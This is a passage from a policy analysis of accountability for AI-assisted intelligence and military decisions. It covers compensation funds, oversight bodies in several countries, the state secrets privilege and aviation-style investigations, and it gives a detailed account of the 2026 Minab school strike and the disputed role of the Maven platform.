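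Under no-fault compensation, a public fund would pay the victims, and a separate inquiry would deal with blame. The US government already compensates its own civilian employees without requiring proof of fault. If the two diplomats had been American, their families would have received benefits in exchange for losing the right to sue the government. Foreign civilians depend on voluntary payments. In 2019, Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these. After the Kunduz strike, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed. A fund on that scale would do little for the driver's family, and even generous payments would provide no information about the translation.

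For the embassy case, the best arrangement is probably a properly financed compensation fund, with responsibility divided by function and a named owner who answers for the connections between functions. The driver's family could then receive money within months, while the inquiry took as long as it needed to examine the missing rule. Once the fund existed, strict liability would add little for the family and would give the service a reason to resist the inquiry.

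## Investigations and outside oversight

The inquiry in the embassy case could divide responsibility because it had the supplier's release notes, the test results and the linguist rule. Whether an inquiry gets such material depends on which body opened the inquiry and what that body can demand.

| Forum | Who can open a case | What it can demand | Whom it reports to | What it can impose | What it publishes |
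|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US command investigation | A commander | Records and testimony from the forces involved | The commander who ordered it | Nothing itself, but the commander can reprimand people, remove them or start a prosecution | Nothing automatically |
| US inspector general | The inspector general, often after a complaint | Agency records, and company documents by subpoena | The agency head and Congress | Nothing, but can refer crimes to prosecutors | Unclassified reports or summaries |
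| Intelligence committees of Congress | The committee | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | The House or Senate | New laws and budget cuts, if Congress agrees | Usually what the executive clears |
| US courts | A person with a legal claim, or a prosecutor | Relevant evidence, unless it is privileged | Higher courts, on appeal | Compensation, orders, criminal penalties | Judgments, sometimes redacted |
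| Canadian review agency (NSIRA) | The agency, or a minister by referral | All information that departments hold, except cabinet secrets | Ministers, and Parliament through an annual report | Nothing binding | Redacted reviews |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | The committee, sometimes at parliament's request | Direct access to systems, and answers under oath | Ministers and parliament | Mostly recommendations, with binding rulings on a few powers | Everything that isn't secret |
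| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPCO) | The commissioner, through inspections | Documents and help from the bodies it inspects | The prime minister, and Parliament through an annual report | Can refuse warrants | An annual report |
| Australian Inspector-General (IGIS) | The inspector-general, a minister or a complainant | Documents, and answers under oath | Agency heads and ministers | Nothing binding | Mostly summaries |

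A command investigation is usually the quickest kind, since it needs only one commander's order. In the US Army, the commander appoints an officer to collect evidence and write findings, which the commander can reject. The officer is normally senior to anyone whose conduct is in question. The officer can get a unit's logs but can't make a software company's engineer answer questions, and would have difficulty examining decisions made by the commander's superiors.

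The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents from a supplier. But in the inquiry into the defence secretary's use of Signal, the secretary declined an interview and the department did not hand over his phone. A defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

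Congressional committees can take on much larger subjects, such as the Iraq estimate, but they often depend on the agency under investigation for access to records. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, they read over six million pages on computers at a CIA site. The CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that five agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the system reserved for the Senate staff. An agency that hosts the logs for an AI inquiry could similarly watch the investigators' searches.

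Parliamentary committees elsewhere tend to have narrower powers. Australia's must review the "administration and expenditure" of six agencies, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*, but the law has long barred it from examining particular operations. Such a committee could ask how much the embassy's translation software cost, but not why it mistranslated a phone call. The Australian committee's review for 2022–23 covered AI and machine learning, and the committee was satisfied with how the agencies ran themselves (Parliament of Australia, 2025).

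### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes, neither involving any reported AI advice, show what military investigators can establish when they have good records. In October 2015, US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

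| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main investigator | Three generals from outside the command in Afghanistan | The Air Force's inspector general |
| Records | Cockpit recordings, messages, a site visit and over 65 interviews | Hours of drone video and 29 interviews |
| Finding | Some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, unintentionally | Errors in execution, but no breach of law |
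| Published | A redacted report, six months later | A press briefing; the report stayed classified |
| Discipline | 16 people | Nobody |

In Kunduz, the crew of an AC-130 gunship took off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft's data link then failed. Afghan troops had supplied the coordinates of a Taliban-held building, but the gunship had moved away to avoid a suspected missile, and from its new position its sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a building matching the verbal description and picked the hospital. They sent its coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there recognized the coordinates as the hospital's. MSF phoned the US military about 12 minutes into the attack, but the gunship kept firing for about 17 more minutes.

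In Kabul, American forces were expecting a second bombing after an attack at the airport had killed 13 of their troops and many Afghans. They had been told to look for a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours, and analysts interpreted ordinary errands, including loading water containers, as preparations for a bombing. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed the mistaken strike on confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended having someone in the room whose job is to challenge the team's conclusion.

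The outcomes may have differed largely because the kinds of error did. In Kunduz, investigators could compare what people did with specific procedures, such as checking coordinates against a list. In Kabul, a group drew a wrong conclusion without clearly breaking a rule. Bad AI advice will often look more like Kabul, because accepting a plausible answer is rarely against the rules. An agency that wants to hold people responsible therefore needs to set specific duties, such as the linguist rule in the embassy case.

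Both inquiries were internal. MSF asked for an independent one by an international fact-finding commission, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the necessary consent. The military defended the Kabul strike until reporters from *The New York Times* traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The newspaper later sued for the records and received 66 redacted pages of an earlier command investigation. They showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and that the military had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. The military still largely decides whether findings are published, and it has not released its inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

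### What review bodies have found about AI

Standing review bodies can investigate without waiting for a disaster. The most critical public findings about AI come from the CTIVD, the Dutch committee that oversees the general intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes unusually strong powers to search the services' systems directly, question staff under oath and hire outside experts. The committee announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis in September 2025.

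A year later, the committee concluded that both services were developing and using AI faster than they were putting rules, safeguards and staff knowledge in place (CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026)). The uses range from analysing large datasets to summarising texts and mapping networks, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD are not fully in* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD* (2026) reported that the services knew too little about what AI they were building and using. The lack of a proper overview also makes it hard for the committee to judge whether they follow the law, according to a broadcaster's report quoted in Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*. The study was meant to map risks and help the committee decide whether to investigate further, so it isn't a finding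 that any use of AI was illegal.

An earlier Dutch inquiry, CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), examined how the services handle bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The logs showed who had searched which data, which is enough to trace a leak. But investigators often couldn't tell whether the person had permission at the time, because access rules had changed and staff had moved between departments. The logs also didn't distinguish between looking something up and using it further.

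The expired waiver in the port case posed the same problem. The committee recommended better logging and automated "data lineage", which could show which datasets the facts in an intelligence report rest on. Ministers promised in a letter to extend the services' internal logging (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

Inspectors in Australia and New Zealand were more reassuring. In *Preliminary Inquiry*, Jessup (2024) asked six Australian agencies about their AI and found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. The agencies weren't using AI to act or decide autonomously, and some were using AI to audit other AI. Jessup recommended making systems easier to audit, especially if they became more autonomous. The inquiry took three months and relied mainly on the agencies' written answers, so it is better evidence of their policies than of what analysts did in practice. It also predates much of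 the recent growth in AI use.

Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that New Zealand's two agencies had been cautious and that neither "relied on AI outputs for decisions". They used AI, for example, to sort large volumes of data for human analysts. This may be only partly reassuring, because sorting determines what an analyst never sees. In the port case, the tool could have hidden Report E even if analysts made every decision. Horsley also found that guidance was scattered across the agencies' filing systems, and asked for one current, easily found source of information on each tool. The inspector-general wants the agencies to build in procedures for outside oversight while they are still adopting AI.

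In Britain, IPCO now uses a framework to identify relevant AI in its inspections, including AI features inside ordinary office software (*Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). The framework covers tools that analyse data obtained through surveillance powers, and concentrates on privacy. An inspector could therefore ask whether translating 900 intercepted calls was lawful and proportionate, but the framework mostly doesn't cover whether "ten weeks" was right. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that the surveillance law itself has serious gaps on AI.

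Canada's NSIRA told ministers in October 2025 that it was starting a review of how national security agencies use and govern AI (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). It still listed the review as in progress that December. Publication can take much longer than the review, because officials first remove sensitive information. NSIRA says only five of the nine reviews it completed in 2024 were public when it published its annual report for that year.

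Most of this oversight concerns legality and privacy. The Dutch committee explicitly leaves the effectiveness of the services to others, including parliament and the national audit office. A service could pass all of these reviews and still give ministers poor advice. The American analytic standards cover quality, but the people who grade products against them work inside the government.

### How secrecy limits the courts

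If a victim's family sues in the United States, the government can use the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether the claim is justified, sometimes without seeing the documents.

The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds*, was about an accident report. In 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading it. A daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy in 2000. The report described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but the courts refused.

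The state secrets privilege can also protect a supplier. In 2010, an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights on which the CIA took prisoners to be tortured. The judges held, by six votes to five, that the case couldn't go ahead without risking the disclosure of state secrets. A company that sold an intelligence service a faulty translation model might escape a lawsuit the same way, even if the fault itself wasn't secret.

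Some lawsuits fail before anyone asks for evidence. In 1998, the United States launched missiles that destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which it had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners argued that the intelligence was wrong, but a US appeals court ruled in 2010 that judges may not second-guess a decision to attack a foreign target. A court that won't review the choice of target won't examine any AI advice behind it either.

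Criminal defendants have better access to secret evidence. Under a 1980 law, the judge can give them a summary in place of secret documents. If the government withholds evidence that the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. An analyst on trial for an AI-related error might therefore see more of the log than the family of someone who died because of it.

Judges in other countries can review national security cases more fully. British civil courts can hear secret evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party but normally can't discuss the evidence with them. In 2022, a district court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state hadn't adequately shown why it considered the compound a military target. That approach gives the government a reason to keep good records, since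 poor ones weaken its defense, while the American state secrets privilege can have the opposite effect.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks (2025), a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, argues that AI makes these older problems worse. Classification already makes national security decisions a black box to the public and, to some extent, to Congress and the courts. AI models add a second black box because even their developers often can't explain an output. Deeks argues that officials who use these models are making decisions outsiders can't see, based on advice they can't fully understand themselves.

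The argument doesn't depend on officials acting in bad faith. Deeks's essay of the same name (Just Security's *The Double Black Box*) points out that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink even among well-meaning people, and that outsiders with different aims can correct for this. It proposes several remedies:

- Congress could regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, under which the president must approve each operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees.
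- If Congress can't agree on that, it could at least require regular reports on how the government uses such AI. It could also set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.
- The executive could have lawyers involved from the start and create a process across agencies for reviewing high-risk tools.
- Allies, state governments and technology companies could use their influence, since the government needs their cooperation and they sometimes know what it is doing.

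Deeks concedes that none of these is a "silver bullet", and notes that Congress already struggles with small staffs, limited expertise and party politics. The covert action model also seems better suited to approving systems than to checking advice, because a president can approve each covert operation but not every question that 1.7 million people put to GenAI.mil. Companies are also uncertain allies, because a supplier that objects to a use may lose the business, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

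The comparison between the two boxes can also mislead. An investigator with the model, the log and the necessary clearance can use reruns like those in the port case to test an opaque model more easily than the metaphor suggests. Secrecy limits who gets that access, so it is probably the more serious obstacle, and Deeks's proposals for Congress are right to focus on it.

### What AI adds to an investigator's needs

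If software had picked out Ahmadi's Corolla in Kabul, the video and interviews would still show what the analysts saw and said, but investigators would also need the software's output, its confidence and the other vehicles it considered. If it had flagged 40 white Corollas that day and at most one carried a bomb, at least 39 of the flags would have been false, which investigators could not learn from the video of a single car.

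They would also need the model as it was on 29 August, before any updates, and would have to obtain it quickly. In 2023, the British foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal of its kind according to the commissioner's office, and the documents did not arrive until September 2024. They were still available after that delay, but a supplier might have withdrawn an AI model in the meantime. An inquiry into AI advice should therefore begin with an order to preserve the model, its settings, the document archive and the logs, even if the argument about who may see them takes another year.

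NSIRA has a right to information held by government departments, so it may be unable to obtain an account of the model's known faults that exists only on the supplier's servers. An American inspector general could subpoena such a document, while an officer running a command investigation would have to rely on the contract. Any contract term on giving evidence to inquiries should therefore cover engineers who lack a clearance but know why the model confuses days with weeks.

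Finally, an investigator needs people who can test a model without the supplier's help. Britain's commissioner has a panel of about six technical experts, and Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether they are a match for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The commissioner oversees about 600 public bodies, and its budget for 2025–26 was cut by about 4 per cent to £15.3 million. Sharing a pool of cleared specialists among inspectors, committees and courts would probably cost less than giving each its own.

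### Learning from errors or punishing them

Aviation investigators mostly avoid questions of blame. Under the international rules for civil air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings, but nobody can use its report on the accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The idea is that pilots and mechanics will speak more openly if they won't lose their jobs for what they say.

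A related American scheme has let pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, provided the mistakes didn't cause an accident. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes aren't protected. Intelligence services could copy this for AI. ICD 505 already requires a way for users to report bad output, but without some protection, an analyst who has put a mistranslation into a finished assessment has little reason to report the error.

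The case for leniency after errors is stronger with AI than with human advisers, because the same fault can mislead thousands of users. Learning about the problem a month earlier could be worth more than punishing one analyst. But aviation combines leniency with public reports and regulators who can ground an aircraft. After the Kabul inquiry, nobody lost a job, and other forces and the public couldn't read the report. Without openness or sanctions, an agency can easily repeat the error. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and promising not to penalise a company that hides a known fault would reward it for doing so.

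The Kunduz case suggests that an inquiry can lead to both punishment and learning. The military disciplined 16 people and required crews to load key information, such as no-strike locations, before take-off. The published report does not show whether witnesses would have revealed more if their careers had been safe.

The US Air Force runs two investigations after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to punish anyone. A separate accident board gathers its own testimony and writes a report for the public, the courts and any disciplinary case. Both boards get the physical evidence and the flight data. In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could refuse freedom of information requests for the confidential statements.

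This seems the best model for serious errors in AI advice. In the embassy case, the analyst could tell the safety board that nobody on the team ever checked translations, and the service could fix the practice within days. The disciplinary inquiry would have to establish negligence from the logs, the rules and its own interviews. The analyst would have weaker protection than a pilot, however, because both inquiries would have the audit trail of AI use, which can contain half-formed questions as well as actions. The service would need to decide in advance which exploratory queries the disciplinary inquiry may read.

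## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American databases still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's inquiry remains unpublished, so much of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

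### The strike and the death toll

The fullest reconstruction is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, which draws on videos, satellite images, rights groups and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff at the Minab school heard the news, they phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

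Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three missiles hit the compound. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press (AP) couldn't verify how many missiles hit the school itself.

Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and the death tolls still differ:

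- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. AP gives the state media figure as 168 people in all.
- Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician.
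- Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, told AP it had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. It puts the total between 157 and 168.
- A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Members of the US House of Representatives wrote of a reported 175 civilians, including 120 children, in an October letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

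The Airwars figure is probably the best, because it rests on identified individuals, and the prosecutor's total is only one lower.

### What US officials have said

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran early on and later said, "I don't think it was us." In a Fox News interview that Cohen quotes, Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

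Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East. He came closest to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

Officials have said much more on condition of anonymity. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The missile type supports the finding of US responsibility. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that only a handful of American allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does.

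### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In 2019, an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An anonymous US official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding didn't spread far enough among intelligence and military staff, and the people who developed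 the target didn't know the building was a school.

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating MIDB, the official database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS. MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. As with the fabricator's report in the 2002 Iraq estimate, the warning was on file but not linked to the claim.

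The no-strike list should have been a second safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating the list. The House members write that the centre went from over thirty staff to seven, and that CENTCOM's own civilian-harm staff reportedly fell from over ten to one. Even a fully staffed centre might not have reviewed the Minab school in time.

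Commanders may also have had a warning. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

If the sources are right, the commanders overrode a known risk instead of overlooking it, which makes the case much more serious. But the sources are anonymous, and Cohen describes the warnings as covering potential targets in Iran generally, so they may not have included this building.

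It also isn't publicly known whether anyone outside the command vetted the target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable for a commander. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war.

The targets should have been checked once more, because people review them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Someone looking only at old information would have had little reason to ask for that comparison. An internet search would have been simpler, since Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

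### What Maven and Claude did

Cooper said AI helps CENTCOM's planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Hudson writes in an opinion piece that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March, during the inquiry, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

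Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Albergotti's sources say the compound had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. Both accounts can be true, because software can recommend a target that people entered years earlier. In that case, the data already misidentified the school as a base, and Maven's recommendation repeated the error.

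Anthropic's Claude was one component of Maven, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti describes it as quickly scanning and summarising relevant documents. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but doesn't say whether the school was among them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing targets.

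None of these accounts describes Claude selecting the school, approving the strike or handling the 2019 note. If Claude did summarise the file on the site, and had access only to the official database, it could not have learned about the note, and an accurate summary of the file would have described a naval facility.

### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans for the strike. They say analysts missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school, and that AI might have caught both. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also calls the strike a human error, caused by a lack of diligence over old data and probably made worse by the cuts to civilian protection. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable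 Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the Kunduz and Kabul strikes.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan does not oppose military AI, but he also warned in Albergotti's article that people could rely too much on a machine's output and cut short their own review.

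That warning resembles the other side's argument. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but objects to asking only whether a machine misidentified the school. It argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

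Bloomberg's investigation in September drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's review. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than those findings. Overreliance is something people do, so the finding fits Shanahan's criticism of the command at least as well as it fits a complaint about the software.

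How far people over-relied on Maven depends on what they thought it had checked. After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. These changes suggest that the earlier version did such checks poorly or not at all. An officer who took a recommendation to mean that a person or the system had confirmed the data would have been wrong.

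Different organisations are responsible for the data and the platform. The DIA oversees the official database, and Maven cannot correct entries in it. Palantir should answer for how its platform presented old data and for what it told users about the platform's limits. The commanders should answer for acting on the recommendation. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company was emphasising civilian protection, which makes its answers about the old data and the platform's limits more important.

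David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. But this doesn't settle whether the person had enough time and information to disagree with Maven's output.

The strongest evidence so far is that old data caused the error. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that a bad database can cause this kind of mistake without modern AI. AI could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets faster than the number of people checking them, or by making an old entry look recently confirmed. Both are plausible, but the public can't judge how much either mattered without the inquiry's evidence.

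### Who has answered so far

After a strike, American analysts assess the damage in three stages. In the first two, they check basic facts, including whether the weapons hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

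Cohen's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had ordered the third by early July. The sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage review by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

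Another US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The official argued that the mistake called for investigators from outside CENTCOM and any other agency that might have had a role in the strike. That is a reasonable argument against leaving the matter to the DIA, which oversees the faulty database, but a weaker one against holding both a DIA review and an independent inquiry. The Air Force runs two separate investigations after a serious crash, and a DIA review could have served as evidence for the inquiry.

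The inquiry also did little at first to help other officers avoid the same mistake while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. One source said CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the strike had told investigators.

A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon hasn't named, led the inquiry. Members of Congress say the general gave CENTCOM an initial version in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, a defence official still described it as ongoing. The US official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

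In October, Bloomberg reported a different reason for the silence. According to DeCamp's summary, Hegseth's advisers had told other Pentagon staff that the public would not see the investigation's report before the 3 November elections, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The elections have passed, and there is still no public sign of the report. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month.

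Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for answers. On 12 March, 121 House members wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in the war. In June, the Senate's draft defence bill proposed restricting three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he provided details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

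Some of the pressure has come from Republicans. Senator Mike Rounds told AP that Congress hadn't received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September, Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles connected the strike to the dismantling of civilian protection. The House members' October letter complained that the Pentagon still hadn't acknowledged responsibility or released its findings.

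Outside bodies have judged the strike but have not been able to punish anyone for it. The UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires.

When a reporter asked whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, Trump replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to *Pentagon*, an NBC story reposted by Reader Supported News. As far as the public record shows, nobody has lost their post over the strike. The only dismissal in Cohen's account, Kruse's, followed a different assessment.

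The military has changed its procedures, but accountability for the old ones has lagged. Besides altering Maven, it has added more public information about civilian activity around targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes are sensible, but they don't fix the original weakness. If Maven flags a wrong entry and nobody corrects the official database, the next planner may have to catch the same mistake.

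### What better accountability would have changed

Linking the analyst's note to the target entry might well have saved the children. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had known it was a school. But CNN's sources describe commanders who bypassed less specific warnings, so the link would have had to block the entry, or at least show the words "now a school" to everyone who opened it.

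A record of what Maven displayed and recommended could settle much of the argument about AI's role in the strike, though it wouldn't have prevented the strike. Investigators could see whether the platform ranked the school, which component produced the recommendation, and how long a person spent on it. They may not have such a record. Airwars reports that the US military, in a statement about strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, said it can't tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If the same is true of Minab, the finding of overreliance may depend mainly on what people remember.

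Source attribution would have been of limited help. A citation for "this is a naval facility" would have led to the official database, which supported the statement and probably influenced the recommendation. The citation would have been both correct and faithful even though the statement was false.

Showing the date of the evidence would have been more useful, but that also has limits. According to The Decoder, the images were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019, and the fence was up by 2016. If both dates are right, the images should have shown a separate compound, and somebody needed to look at them closely.

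Properly reviewing each target was perhaps the best chance of preventing the strike. If a reviewer spent ten minutes per target searching maps and business listings, a thousand targets would take 167 hours, or about 17 people working one ten-hour day. The military had compiled the list over decades, so staff could have done this weeks before the war. They would have needed to search new sources, because staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and checking the same file again would probably have had the same result.

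Naming two responsible officials before the strike could have made a difference. One would have been responsible for each target entry and certified when someone last checked it against current evidence. The other would have had to sign a written reason before overriding a warning about old data. An officer in a hurry might click past an alert but hesitate to sign a statement giving expediency as the reason. After the strike, investigators would have known on the first day whom to ask about the database and the warnings. Someone would also have needed to be responsible for the connection between the analyst's tool and the database, since each may have worked as its managers intended.

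Attacking the base during school hours would have been unsafe even with all of these measures. AP places the school inside the same walled compound as the base, where missiles hit at least five buildings. If the map had labeled the school correctly, planners would have had to estimate the danger to the pupils and perhaps choose a different time or weapon, but someone could still have accepted the risk.

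Better records also would not stop a weapon from missing. On 1 September, an explosion killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. According to the House members' letter, The Washington Post reported that six American weapons had been aimed at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. The intelligence about that target may have been accurate.

The measures also can't force the government to publish what it knows. CENTCOM ran the campaign, commissioned the inquiry into the strike and held the findings for months. A complete log would make it easier to write the unclassified account the senators want, but Hegseth has said only that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right".
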